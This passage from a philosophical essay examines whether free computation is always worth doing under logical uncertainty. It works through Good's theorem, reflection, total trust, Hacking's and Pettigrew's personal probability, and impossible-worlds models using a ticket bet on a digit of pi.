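Reflection implies the martingale property. P(A) is the average of P(A | Q(A) = q) over the possible values of q, weighted by their probabilities. By reflection, P(A | Q(A) = q) = q, so P(A) is the expected value of Q(A).

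Both conditions imply that someone who is sure what their credence will be tomorrow should have that credence today. Skyrms concludes that deliberation can produce information by computation only if its results are uncertain beforehand.

### Why a stable average is not enough

A reasoner needs more than the martingale property. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in a statement H, and overnight it will move to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Their expected credence tomorrow is 0.5, so the martingale property holds, but the direction of the move is unrelated to whether H is true.

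Tomorrow, a bookmaker will offer two tickets at 70 cents each. One pays $1 if H is true and the other pays $1 if H is false. Someone whose credence in H is 0.5 today values each ticket at 50 cents, so if they decided today, they would decline both. If their credence moves to 0.9 before the offer, they will buy the ticket on H and expect to make 20 cents. If it moves to 0.1, they will buy the other ticket and again expect to make 20 cents. But by today's credence, whichever ticket they buy has an even chance of paying out, so today they expect to lose 20 cents by "learning", even though the change of credence is itself free.

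The usual mathematical argument for the theorem makes it clear where this goes wrong. Let φ(p) be the expected utility of the best available act for someone with credence p. For the digit ticket, φ(p) is the larger of zero and 10p − 2 dollars, which is flat up to p = 0.2 and rises from there. The graph of φ is always convex (it never bends downwards), because it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each act. For a convex function, the average of its values at several points is at least its value at the average point. By the martingale property, the average of tomorrow's credences is today's, so

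E[φ(Q(A))] ≥ φ(P(A)).

This is true of the drifting bettor, for whom the left side is 20 cents and the right side is zero. But the left side is what they expect to *believe* tomorrow about their prospects. To conclude that they will actually do better, they need to think today that tomorrow's beliefs will be reliable.

Philosophers disagree about which quantity to call the value of information. Pettigrew reports that Simon Huttegger and Michael Nielsen, following Skyrms, define it as today's expectation of tomorrow's expected utility, which here is a gain of 20 cents. Pettigrew prefers today's expectation of what tomorrow's choice will in fact pay, which is a loss of 20 cents. The two definitions give the same value when the person conditionalises on a partition. When they differ, Pettigrew's seems right for someone deciding whether to let their credence change.

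Reflection rules out the drift and restores the theorem. Conditional on tomorrow's credence being q, today's credence is also q, so the two give every act the same expected utility. The act the person will choose tomorrow is therefore also best by today's conditional credence, so it is at least as good as the act they would choose today. Since this holds for every possible q, it also holds on average. This is Good's proof with "tomorrow's credence is q" as the finding. If the payoffs depend on several statements, reflection has to hold for the person's whole set of credences at once.

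In the digit ticket example, suppose a quick, unreliable program has a 0.2 probability of raising the buyer's credence in a 7 to 0.5, and otherwise lowers it to 0. The average is 0.1, her present credence. If reflection holds, the digit really is 7 in half of the cases where her credence rises to 0.5. Whenever it rises, she will buy a ticket worth $5 for $2, so the program is worth 0.2 × $3, or 60 cents. But if the program's output has no connection with the digit, she will pay $2 for a ticket that is still worth only $1, and running the program will lose her an average of 0.2 × $1, or 20 cents.

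People sometimes have good reason to expect that reflection will fail. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who knows that the Sirens' song will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. His current credence in the danger is high even on the supposition that his later credence will be low, so he arranges beforehand to be unable to act on his later belief.

Skyrms and Huttegger turn this into a test of whether a change of credence is learning. It counts as learning only if, for every decision the person might face, they would be at least as happy to decide after the change as before it. By this test, the buyer can count a computation's output as information if she expects her credences after the run to guide her decisions better than her current ones do.

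### When findings overlap

Ahmed and Salow think Good's theorem may fail even for a careful person who conditionalises on true evidence. They imagine a clock with a single hand and no markings. The hand can point in any of 60 directions, which we can number from 0 to 59, and anyone who looks can tell its direction only to within one place. If it points to 53, the evidence is that it points to 52, 53 or 54. If it points to 52, the evidence is that it points to 51, 52 or 53. These findings overlap, so they don't form a partition.

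A bookmaker sells two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the number is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, the bettor has credence 0.5 in each and buys neither. If the hand points to 53, looking leaves two even numbers and one odd number possible. The bettor's credence in "even" rises to 2/3, so they buy the "even" ticket, which loses because 53 is odd. They buy the losing ticket at every other position too, so looking is certain to cost them 60 cents, and they know this beforehand.

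Ahmed and Salow's counterexample depends on their claim that people do not always know exactly what their evidence is, since someone who knew that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand points to the middle number. They admit that this claim is controversial, but they think it is enough that the supposed platitude depends on whether it is true. (Their other counterexample uses preferences that break the axioms of expected utility theory.) They defend the weaker advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and to look first when that is a way of doing so.

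A 7 on a screen is clear, so this example poses little problem for the buyer. It may matter more to someone with only a vague sense of how far their reasoning has got.

Overlapping findings are not always harmful. Suppose the buyer's program prints a message if the digit is 7 and nothing otherwise, and she is too inattentive to learn anything from silence. She buys the ticket if she sees a message; otherwise her credence stays at 0.1 and she declines. The program is still worth 80 cents to her, even though she fails to infer from silence that the digit is not 7.

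This is no accident of the payoffs. Das, in *Externalism and the Value of Information*, sets out a theorem of the economist John Geanakoplos that covers such cases. Free evidence never lowers expected utility, in any decision, if it meets three conditions:

- The evidence is always true.
- If a person's evidence in one world leaves a second world open, it also leaves open every world that their evidence in the second world would leave open.
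- If two possible bodies of evidence overlap, one of them includes all the worlds that the other does.

The silent program meets all three. The clock doesn't, because its findings overlap without either containing the other.

The inattentive buyer lacks the martingale property. Her credence will be 1 with probability 0.1 and will stay at 0.1 with probability 0.9, so she expects it to average 0.19. Reflection fails too, since on the supposition that her credence stays at 0.1, the digit is certainly not 7. A weaker condition is therefore enough to make free information safe. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, identify it and call it total trust. For any quantity X and any number t, it requires that

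E_today[X | E_tomorrow[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

For example, the buyer must today expect the ticket to pay at least $5, given that tomorrow she will expect it to pay at least $5. The inattentive buyer meets the condition because she will expect at least $5 only if she sees the message, and in that case the ticket pays $10. The drifting bettor fails it because their credence in H today is still 0.5, given that their later credence will be at least 0.9.

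Dorst and colleagues prove that deciding with tomorrow's credences instead of today's is never worse in expectation exactly when a person totally trusts tomorrow's credences. This trust must cover all quantities, not just the probabilities of statements. In their example with three worlds, a person trusts tomorrow's credences about every statement, but there is a gamble that is unfavourable by today's credences and certain to be favourable by tomorrow's.

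How the conditions compare depends on whether the person will know their own credences tomorrow. The inattentive buyer evidently won't know hers. If she did, she could infer from her unchanged credence of 0.1 that there was no message and that the digit is not 7. The table shows what role each condition plays in ensuring that the change never lowers expected utility, whatever the decision.

| | Sure of their own credences tomorrow | Perhaps unsure of them |
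|---|---|---|
| Martingale property for each statement at issue | Necessary, not sufficient | Neither |
| Reflection for all credences together | Necessary and sufficient | Sufficient, not necessary |
| Total trust | Necessary and sufficient | Necessary and sufficient |

### Betting against someone who expects to change their mind

There is another argument for the martingale property, which the statistician Michael Goldstein and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed in the early 1980s. It is a Dutch book argument with bets at two different times. Suppose the buyer has credence 0.1 in a 7 today but expects that, after a night of thinking about pi, her credence will average 0.3. A trader proposes three deals:

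1. Today he pays her $1 for her promise to pay him $10 if the digit is 7.
2. Today he sells her, for $3, a note that will pay her tomorrow $10 times whatever her credence in a 7 is then.
3. Tomorrow he lets her cancel the promise for $10 times her credence at that time.

Each price is fair by her credences when she accepts it. Tomorrow, the note pays her exactly what it costs to cancel the promise. She has received $1 and paid $3, so she has lost $2 whatever the digit is and whatever her credence has become. If she expected her credence to fall on average, the trader could reverse the deals.

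This argument doesn't assume that she updates by conditionalising or by any other rule, so it matters for what Jeffrey called radical probabilism, the view that credences can change rationally without anyone becoming certain of anything new. On this view, a reasoner can change their mind in many ways but shouldn't expect to change it in a particular direction.

The three deals don't work against the drifting bettor, whose credences have the martingale property. But the trader can agree today to buy a $1 ticket on H from the bettor for 50 cents if the bettor's credence in H rises to 0.9, or to sell the bettor one for 50 cents if it falls to 0.1. These prices are fair today, because the bettor's current credence in H, conditional on either change, is still 0.5. Tomorrow, the trader sells the ticket back for 90 cents in the first case or buys it back for 10 cents in the second, so the bettor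 loses 40 cents either way. Skyrms shows that for someone who will know their own credences tomorrow, reflection is necessary and sufficient to avoid a sure loss of this sort, as long as the trader knows no more than they do.

I think these results are more useful as a test of whether a change is worth trusting than as proof that anyone is irrational. Ulysses would be open to a sure loss if he traded after hearing the song, but he isn't irrational to foresee how the song will affect him. The inattentive buyer, who expects her credence to average 0.19, could lose 90 cents on the three deals, even though her free program can't harm her in any ordinary decision. Dorst and colleagues point out that the terms of the later bet in such schemes depend on the person's later credence, and they doubt that this kind of loss shows irrationality. If the terms of every bet are fixed in advance, a sure loss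 is possible only when total trust fails.

When a bet is on a mathematical fact, it is harder to say what it means for the trader to know no more than the buyer. A trader with the same axioms and a faster computer could work out the digit and win money from a buyer with a credence of 0.1, even though he has no information that she lacks in ordinary probability theory's sense. An argument of this kind about logical uncertainty therefore has to limit what the trader can compute as well as what he has observed.

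### Deciding what to compute

Computer scientists have used the same idea to decide which computations a machine should run. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about. They treated each computation as an act whose value is the expected improvement in the machine's eventual choice minus the utility lost to the time it takes. A chess program, for instance, should examine another line of play only if the result might lead it to a sufficiently better move. A chapter of Icard's *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014) starts from Savage's problem and Hacking's reply, and also analyses metareasoning in terms of the value of information.

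The machine has to compare deciding now with a complete plan that ends in a decision. Almost no single step in computing the quadrillionth digit would change the buyer's credence, so a controller that evaluated only the next step would assign no value to starting, even though the whole run is worth 80 cents. It would also be a mistake to keep computing forever because each further step is free and might help. Skyrms notes that Good's theorem doesn't support this policy, since someone who always waits for more free information never acts on it.

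Metareasoning of this kind starts with probabilities for the results of computations. A model of logical uncertainty has to explain where these come from and how they change. To guarantee that free computation never lowers the buyer's expected utility, it should meet the following conditions:

1. Before the run, her credences in the possible results total 1, and every result she can't yet exclude has a credence above 0.
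2. The model specifies what she learns when the run finishes, and her credence in each result equals her credence that a run she trusts will show it.
3. There is a rule for how her credences change, and she can count on following it.
4. Her credence today equals the credence she expects to have, on average, after the run.
5. On the supposition that the run will leave her with a certain credence, she has that credence now. If she may be unsure of her own credences afterwards, total trust can take the place of this condition and the previous one.

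## Personal possibility: counting what the reasoner has not ruled out

The buyer of the digit ticket needs a credence in each digit she might see, which the usual axioms don't allow. In 1967, Hacking proposed keeping most of the mathematics of probability but changing what counts as possible. In his theory, something is possible for a person if they don't know it to be false. So all ten digits are possible for the buyer until she finds out which one is right.

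### Hacking's axioms

Hacking attaches credences to sentences instead of propositions, so a person can be certain of "2 + 2 = 4" and unsure of "5,801 is prime". The probability axioms apply to these sentences only as far as the person's knowledge goes. If she knows that a sentence is a logical truth, she must give it probability 1. If she knows that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that either is true must be the sum of their probabilities. The buyer knows that a decimal place holds exactly one digit, so her credences in the ten answers must total 1. Since she doesn't know which answer is right, she may give each 0.1.

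Hacking did not require people to know the consequences of what they know. Someone may know p, know that q is true if p is, and know that the inference from these to q is valid, yet not know q because they haven't thought to combine them. Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* reports that Hacking thought requiring people to make such inferences would bring them close to divine knowledge. Long proofs, after all, consist of steps just as simple.

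He also changed the betting argument so that a bet pays only when people find out the answer, and the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. One of the two bets that Savage's bettor would accept is sure to lose, but a bookmaker who hasn't computed the digit can't tell which one to offer her. If he offers both, she pays $9 in total and gets back $10 whatever the digit is. To show that she is irrational, the bookmaker would need a set of bets that loses in every case she hasn't ruled out, and there is no such set.

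Hacking also pointed out that Bayesians were making two separate assumptions. The static assumption is that a person's credences at any one time obey the axioms. The dynamic assumption is that people conditionalise on what they learn. The Dutch book arguments of the time supported only the static assumption, because they concerned bets that a person would accept all at once. They did not rule out cancelling old odds after learning something new and posting new ones unrelated to the old conditional odds, as long as the new odds were coherent among themselves. The philosopher David Lewis later showed how a bookmaker could profit from such a change, provided he knew beforehand how the person planned to make it.

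The buyer needs the dynamic assumption because the static axioms permit her credence of 0.1 before the run and 1 after it, but don't connect the two.

### Paying for each step of a calculation

Hacking used this theory to measure the value of thinking. His bettor faces a problem in binary arithmetic and has three answers that he can't yet rule out. He may bet on one and wins a prize if it is right.

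| Answer | Credence | Prize if right | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| Second | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| Third | 0.2 | $4 | $0.80 |

If he doesn't calculate, he expects 80 cents whichever answer he backs. If he calculates first, he will back the right answer in every case, so he expects the sum of the last column, $2.40. The calculation is therefore worth $1.60 to him. If each step costs 25 cents, six steps cost $1.50 and seven cost $1.75, so he should calculate if the problem takes six steps or fewer and otherwise just pick an answer.

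At the same price, the buyer of the digit ticket should pay for at most three steps, because the computation is worth only 80 cents to her. She is therefore right not to compute the digit unless someone else pays for it.

### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

Pettigrew rebuilt Hacking's theory in 2020 using worlds. A world assigns true or false to each sentence that a person has a credence in, and the assignment may break the laws of logic. A world is personally possible if nothing the person has done, such as looking, remembering or reasoning, has ruled it out.

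The norm of Personal Probabilism replaces the usual axioms. It requires that a total weight of 1 can be divided among the personally possible worlds so that the person's credence in each sentence equals the total weight of the worlds where that sentence is true. The person doesn't need to have credences in the worlds themselves.

If C is the sentence "A or B", someone who hasn't noticed this has eight personally possible worlds, one for each combination of truth values for A, B and C. Their credences in the three sentences can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and they can even have a lower credence in C than in A. Once they see what C means, only four worlds remain, one for each combination of truth values for A and B. Their credence in C must now be at least as high as their credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they then discover that A and B are incompatible,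 their credence in C must equal that sum. The ordinary axioms thus constrain the person's credences one at a time, as the person notices the facts that make them apply.

The ten sentences about the digit can be labeled true or false in 1,024 ways. The buyer knows that exactly one is true, which leaves ten worlds, weighted by her credences in the ten digits.

The arguments for Personal Probabilism are the old arguments from betting and accuracy, with personally possible worlds in place of logically possible ones. Pettigrew defends the replacement with the example of someone who has never heard that the actor Cary Grant was born Archibald Leach. This person will accept some bets that lose money in every genuinely possible world, because the two names belong to one man in all of them. Yet the person has made no mistake. It is hard to see why ignorance of a theorem should be irrational if ignorance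 of this necessary fact is not.

He also shows how the model represents reasoning. A student called Jonas has to find out whether p → (q → p) is a tautology. Its truth table has four rows, so there are sixteen possible final columns, and Jonas starts with equal credence in each. The formula is a tautology only if the column has four Ts, so his initial credence that it is one is 1/16. When he works out the first row and gets a T, he rules out half of the columns and his credence rises to 1/8. The next two rows raise it to 1/4 and 1/2, and the last makes him certain. The buyer's program rules out possibilities in the same way, but it removes nine of her ten worlds at once when it finishes.

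### How credences change when worlds drop out

Jonas could conditionalise because he had a credence in every possible column. A person whose credences don't cover the worlds one by one may have no conditional credence to use. Pettigrew's more general rule is superconditioning. Suppose that the person will learn which of several groups of worlds, E₁, E₂ and so on, contains the actual one, and has planned new credences for each case. Let c(X) be the present credence in a sentence X, and cᵢ(X) the planned credence after learning Eᵢ. The plan is a superconditioning plan if there are weights λ for the worlds, totalling 1, such that

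c(X) = the sum of λ over all worlds where X is true,

and, for every Eᵢ whose total weight is above 0,

cᵢ(X) = (the sum of λ over the worlds in Eᵢ where X is true) / (the sum of λ over all worlds in Eᵢ).

The person changes their credences as if they had always had credences in the worlds themselves and had conditionalised on those.

In his worked example, someone understands that C is "A or B" and is about to learn whether A and B are both true. The left half of the table shows the weights of the four worlds, and the right half shows the resulting credences.

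| | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2/12 | 1/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| After learning "both true" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After learning "not both true" | 0 | 1/10 | 6/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

The present credence in each sentence is the average of the two planned credences, weighted by 2/12 and 10/12. For A, this gives 2/12 × 1 + 10/12 × 1/10 = 1/4. Superconditioning therefore implies a form of the martingale property.

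Pettigrew proves that anyone with a different sort of plan is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets made at two different times that together lose them money in every personally possible world. He also proves that some other combination of present credences and plan would be more accurate than theirs in all of those worlds.

### When no sentence expresses what the person learned

Sometimes a person learns that a sentence they already had in mind is true. Pettigrew takes an example from the philosopher Daniel Garber. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein found that his gravitational equations implied it. The discovery rightly raised confidence in the equations. Suppose a physicist has credences only in the equations and in the anomaly. Removing the world where the equations are true and there is no anomaly changes nothing, because the physicist is already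 certain of the anomaly and so gives that world no credence. The physicist needs a separate credence in the sentence "the equations entail the anomaly", which can then rise to 1 and raise confidence in the equations.

Other learning doesn't correspond to any such sentence. Someone who discovers that C means "A or B" had credences in A, B and C, but none in a sentence about how they are related. The discovery rules out four of the eight worlds. Superconditioning covers this case, but it requires surprisingly little. Suppose that the person's credence in each of the three sentences is 1/2. These credences fit a weighting that gives half to the world where all three are true and half to the world where all three are false, which makes the discovery certain. They also fit a weighting that gives half to the world where only C is false and half to the world where only C is true, which makes the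 discovery impossible. So the credences don't determine how likely the discovery is.

They barely restrict the response to it either. Consider these weights:

| A | B | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | 0.01 |
| True | True | False | 0.49 |
| False | True | False | 0.01 |
| False | False | True | 0.49 |

Each sentence again gets 1/2. If the person learns what C means, only the first of these worlds remains possible, so they become certain that A is true and B is false. Nobody should draw that conclusion from the meaning of "or", but the plan satisfies superconditioning. To exclude it, the theory would need a constraint on which weights are reasonable. The buyer avoids the problem because her credences in the ten digits allow only one weighting.

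In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) asks when a change of credence could have come from learning something, even something the person cannot put into words. A change qualifies if we can add detail to the person's possibilities and then find a partition whose members, when conditionalised on, produce all the possible new credences. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell had settled the question for a single change. With finitely many possibilities, the only requirement is that nothing with probability 0 gains a positive probability. Huttegger proves that a set of possible changes qualifies exactly when the old credences are a weighted average of the possible new ones.

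He treats failure of this test as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that the change didn't come from learning. If a change passes, the theorem shows that some learning experience could have produced it, but not that one did. The drifting bettor passes because their present credence of 0.5 in H is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values it may move to. In the more detailed model that the theorem supplies, H has probability 0.9 when the bettor's credence is 0.9. But a bettor need not accept that model, and this one thinks the drift has nothing to do with H.

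### Does free thinking always pay?

The static axioms and the rule for changing credences are now both in place, so we can ask whether they guarantee that free computation is never expected to do harm. If the person has a credence in every personally possible world, Good's proof applies as it stands. If not, there are only the weights to calculate with, and several weightings may fit. Pettigrew states the theorem for all of them. Let a be the act that is best by the person's present credences, and aᵢ the act that is best by the credences planned for Eᵢ. For any weights λ that fit the present credences, he says,

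the sum over all worlds of λ × u(a)

is no more than

the sum over all groups Eᵢ, and all worlds in each, of λ × u(aᵢ).

In this generality the claim is false, and the digit ticket provides a counterexample. Let D be "the digit is 7" and S be "the screen will show a 7". Suppose that the buyer has credence 0.1 in each but no credence in "D and S", and that she hasn't yet put together what she knows about the program and the screen. She plans to become certain of D if she sees a 7 and certain that D is false if she doesn't. All the weightings that fit her present credences have this form, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.1:

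| | Screen shows a 7 | Screen shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| Digit is 7 | x | 0.1 − x |
| Digit is not 7 | 0.1 − x | 0.8 + x |

She will buy the ticket if the screen shows a 7. She then makes $8 with weight x and loses $2 with weight 0.1 − x, so compared with turning the ticket down at once, looking is worth 8x − 2(0.1 − x), or 10x − 0.2 dollars. This is the familiar 80 cents when x is 0.1 and zero when x is 0.02. When x is 0, she expects to lose 20 cents by looking, although this weighting fits her present credences as well as any other.

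The inequality does hold for weights that generate the planned credences as well as the present ones. Each aᵢ is then the best available act within its group of worlds by those weights, so Good's argument works. The payoffs must also depend on sentences that the person has credences in, as the ticket's payoff depends on D, or the credences won't determine which act is best. Only x = 0.1 fits the buyer's plan, since any other value would leave her in some doubt about the digit after she had seen the screen. In Pettigrew's example with A and B, only one set of weights fits the present credences, so requiring the weights to generate the planned credences too makes no difference.

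This correction makes the theorem true, but it doesn't determine which plan the buyer should adopt. She could instead plan to become certain that the digit is *not* 7 if she sees a 7, and to raise her credence in a 7 to 1/9 if she sees anything else. That plan satisfies superconditioning too, with x = 0. She would then never buy the ticket, and the computation would be worth nothing to her. Neither the betting argument nor the accuracy argument favours the sensible plan over this one.

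She still has to infer that the screen will show a 7 exactly when the digit is 7, which takes one short step if she knows that the program is correct and the machine is reliable. This inference rules out the two worlds where they differ, so x must be 0.1 and the computation is worth 80 cents. The model can therefore guarantee that her free computation is worthwhile, but only after she has connected what she will see with what she is betting on.

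### Whether the theory asks too little

Dogramaci objects that norms of this kind can't be broken. He is criticizing a related theory by the philosopher Robbie Williams, in which the relevant worlds are those that, for the person, might be actual. A logic student may follow a correct proof and be certain of its premises, but still not be certain of its conclusion. The student can say that the conclusion might be false, and that seems enough for a world where it is false to count as possible for the student. Similarly, someone may give rain and snow a credence of 1/2 each, but give "rain or snow" only 3/4. We could always say that this person thinks it might both rain and snow, rather than call them incoherent.

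Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has confused two claims. Even if there is no sentence that everybody must be certain of, it doesn't follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. Pettigrew has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every world where this fails and must be certain of it. He could still violate this requirement, because ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes, and the link between them might fail on some occasion and leave him with a credence of 0.5.

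This reply works if there are facts about what a person has ruled out that don't depend on their credences or on what they say might be true. There plainly are such facts when the person has finished a truth table or a computation. It is less clear that there are when they only half remember a proof. Williams suggested to Dogramaci that the logic a person accepts could limit which worlds are possible for them. But then someone who accepts classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic would have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the original problem would return.

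Dogramaci's own solution combines Hacking's link to knowledge with Harman's condition about a person's interests. He also replaces what people know with what they are in a position to know, since otherwise they could escape a requirement just by refusing to believe something. They can know the result of a simple deductive step in this sense, but not a remote theorem they have no proof of. His basic norms are about reasoning rather than about credences at a moment:

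- Someone considering a statement, together with evidence that puts them in a position to know it, must become certain of it on the basis of that evidence.
- Someone considering a list of statements who can know that exactly one is true must adjust their credences to total 1. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, and that they didn't do it together, has to do this.
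- Someone who can know that p is not true while q is false must not stay more confident of p than of q. They must raise one credence or lower the other.

These norms correctly require the buyer's credences in the ten digits to total 1 before the run, and require her to be certain of the 7 after it. They don't determine what her credence in a 7 should be beforehand, or how her other credences should change. That would take norms for conditional credence, which Dogramaci discusses in a companion paper.

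Skipper and Bjerring object, for a different reason, that Hacking's theory doesn't address what people are able to infer. They imagine an employee who knows that the boss is in a generous mood only if she cycled to work. The employee sees no bicycle in the rack and decides not to ask for a pay rise today. People make such inferences all the time, but Hacking's theory doesn't require anyone to make even the simplest of them. Skipper and Bjerring cite Ellery Eells, who observed in 1985 that on Hacking's account people count as rational so long as they are unaware of any incoherence in their credences.

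Pettigrew accepts that his theory doesn't explain how people come to rule worlds out. He says that Bayesians usually don't explain this for observation either, and that he could adopt Skipper and Bjerring's own model, which describes what a person can reach in a given number of steps. This division of labour seems reasonable, but someone deciding whether to spend ten minutes on a problem needs to know what they might achieve in that time, so the theory of value will eventually need an account of how people rule worlds out.

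The theory also applies when the reasoning is bad. The philosopher Julia Staffel raises the case where Jonas carelessly writes an F in the second row of his truth table and becomes certain of a logical falsehood. Under the theory, he should conditionalise on that falsehood. Pettigrew agrees, and places the fault in how Jonas became certain, as when someone's eyesight fails for a moment and they mistake a green hat for a yellow one. Similarly, a buyer whose trusted program has a bug would be right to buy the ticket when it prints a 7, even if the digit is 3.

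### Whether it excuses laziness

Hacking argues that the value of information gives people a reason to think, and Pettigrew develops this idea. It responds to the worry that if people don't have to be certain of what they haven't worked out, they can stay coherent by never working anything out. On Hacking's view, they can be criticised for failing to think when the expected gain outweighs the time and effort. It takes almost no effort to see that if neither A nor B is true, then A is not true, so a person with any use for this fact has no excuse for doubting it. The standard also varies between people. Pettigrew would be irrational to doubt de Morgan's laws, having taught them for years, but a student in the first week of a logic course might not be.

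The same standard applies to a choice between thinking and looking. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Jane Friedman. A glazier is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building to prepare a bid for a lucrative contract. She has reached 2,000 and knows that there are at most 10,000. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west, and she has seen on a map that Park Avenue is parallel to it. She could work out the direction of Park Avenue with a little thought, but she would lose count. She has credence 1/4 in each of four directions and 1/8,000 in each possible number of windows. Her bid depends only on the number of windows, so she should keep counting. If she had instead overheard someone describe possible symptoms of a stroke, she should stop counting and think about those.

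This answers the charge of laziness in many cases, but the value of thinking depends on the person's own credences, which the theory hardly restricts. A buyer who for no reason assigns a credence of 0.001 to a 7 will value the computation at less than a cent. Her credences can still total 1, and a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can't exploit them. The theory gives us grounds to criticise her for not thinking when her credences make it worthwhile, but not for having credences that make it look pointless.

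### Whether omniscience comes back

The opposite worry is that the theory still demands too much. Personal Probabilism requires certainty about any sentence that is true in all of a person's personally possible worlds. A person might fail to notice that a sentence is true in all of them, just as people fail to notice that a complicated formula is a tautology. Pettigrew replies that the two cases differ. A sentence is true in all the remaining worlds only if the person's own thinking or experience has ruled out every world where it is false, and he says this can't happen without the person realising it.

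A person who rules out worlds on separate occasions can, it seems, be required to be certain of something she has never inferred. Suppose the glazier once worked out, as an exercise, that if the two avenues are parallel and Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west, then Park Avenue does too. Later she sees on the map that they are parallel, and after that she overhears the direction of Madison Avenue. Each time she rules out some worlds, and in all those that remain, Park Avenue runs from north-east to south-west. She therefore has to be certain of that, even if she has never put the three facts together. Hacking's original theory doesn't require this, because it deals with known sentences one by one. Pettigrew's theory uses the worlds left after everything a person has ruled out, so it brings back a version of the requirement that Hacking wanted to avoid.

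This is much less than logical omniscience, since it covers only connections the person has already checked. It is still a problem for someone who has a hundred checked steps on a hundred slips of paper and hasn't yet seen where they lead. But it makes no difference to the digit ticket, because checking every step of the buyer's computation would be as much work as running the program.

### The cost of deciding whether to think

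Hacking's bettor decides whether to calculate by doing another calculation. He multiplies three credences by three prizes, adds the results and subtracts 80 cents, for six operations in all. If these also cost 25 cents each, he spends $1.50 to find out that calculating is worth $1.60. Even if the original problem then takes only one step, he can expect to end up with only 65 cents, less than the 80 cents he could have had by picking an answer without thinking. He would have done better to skip the comparison, but establishing that would have required a further comparison with its own cost, and so on without end.

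Including the time and effort of thinking in the calculation doesn't help, because each new calculation takes more time and effort that it leaves out. If rationality required working out the expected utility of every piece of thinking before starting it, nobody could rationally start thinking.

The regress doesn't arise if expected utility is a standard for judging choices and not a procedure for making them. Pettigrew takes this view when he discusses attention, which people often direct without choosing to. He holds that decision theory can assess selections nobody made consciously, including those made by an animal or an algorithm, and that it can assess lasting dispositions as well as single acts. When a few dollars are at stake, the bettor might habitually work out short sums and guess the answers to long ones. If this habit does better on average than the alternatives open to him, it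 is a good one, even if he has never calculated its value. This standard is less help to a bettor deciding whether to keep deliberating, since at some point he has to stop without having shown that it was the best place to stop.

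## Impossible worlds: giving probability to what cannot be true

Nine of the ten worlds the buyer has not ruled out break the laws of arithmetic, so they are impossible worlds of the kind Hintikka proposed. If impossible worlds can have probabilities like any others, the buyer's 0.1 is an ordinary probability and the value theorem may apply to it. Whether it applies depends on what else is true in such a world and what a ticket pays there.

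### Worlds where logic fails

Hintikka argued in 1975 that people who don't follow up every consequence of what they know have to take seriously some options that only look possible. His examples were the "urn models" of the logician Veikko Rantala. Ordinarily, "everyone" and "someone" range over one fixed population. In an urn model, each of these words stands for a draw from an urn whose contents may change between draws. "Everyone is Finnish, and someone knows someone who isn't Finnish" can be true in such a model, because the urn may hold only Finns at the first draw and a Swede at the second.

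Rantala's later method, from 1982, drops the urns and gives each impossible world a list of the sentences that are true there. The list may contain both a sentence and its negation, or neither. A person believes whatever is true in all the worlds they can't rule out, possible or impossible. Someone can therefore believe the axioms of arithmetic but not a certain theorem, because an impossible world they can't rule out has the axioms on its list but not the theorem.

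*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) adds probability to these lists. It divides credence among worlds in the usual way, except that some of the worlds may be impossible. In one example, Alice wonders which of several large numbers are prime. She considers one world for each combination of answers, though all but one are impossible. The description of each world leaves out how multiplication works there. If Alice looked closely at a world where a composite number is "prime", she would find two factors. A simple test removes the worlds that are clearly impossible. It might recognise that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. As Alice computes more, the test improves and removes more worlds.

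The buyer of the digit ticket gives a weight of 0.1 to each of ten worlds, w₀ to w₉. In w₃, the digit is 3 and the machine will show a 3. If the digit is in fact 7, only w₇ is a possible world.

A model that gives probability to impossible worlds can still be an ordinary probability model. List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, starts with any set of sentences that contains the negation of each of its members. A candidate world contains exactly one sentence from each pair of a sentence and its negation. The modeller then decides which candidates are "tenable" for the person, meaning that the person cannot currently show them to be inconsistent. Any division of a total probability of 1 among the tenable candidates satisfies the usual axioms, even if some of those candidates are in fact inconsistent.

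### Why the value theorem carries over

Good's proof adds up weights over worlds, and it never uses the assumption that the worlds are logically possible. It needs only the following:

1. The weights of the worlds total 1.
2. In each world, the computation has exactly one result.
3. In each world, each act has exactly one utility.
4. When the result comes in, the person drops the worlds with other results and scales up the weights of the rest.

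The second requirement divides the worlds into separate sets, one for each result. These sets serve as the findings in Good's proof, and the rest of the proof holds unchanged.

Reflection follows too. Suppose that several results would each leave the person with credence q in A. In the set of worlds for each result, the A-worlds have a share q of the weight, so they also have a share q of the weight of all these sets together. The person's present credence in A, conditional on their later credence being q, is therefore q. Averaging over the possible values of q gives the martingale property.

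The run is therefore still worth 80 cents to the buyer. Cozic's *Impossible States at Work* generalises this substitution, replacing the idealised beliefs in a model of choice with probabilities over worlds that may be impossible. Savage's suspicion that such a theory would lead to paradox looks too pessimistic for a reasoner with a short list of possible results.

However, the calculation treats w₃ as little more than a label. The buyer also has beliefs about her program, the rules of addition and which statements follow from others, and a fuller model has to specify which of these beliefs are true in w₃.

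### If any list of sentences counts as a world

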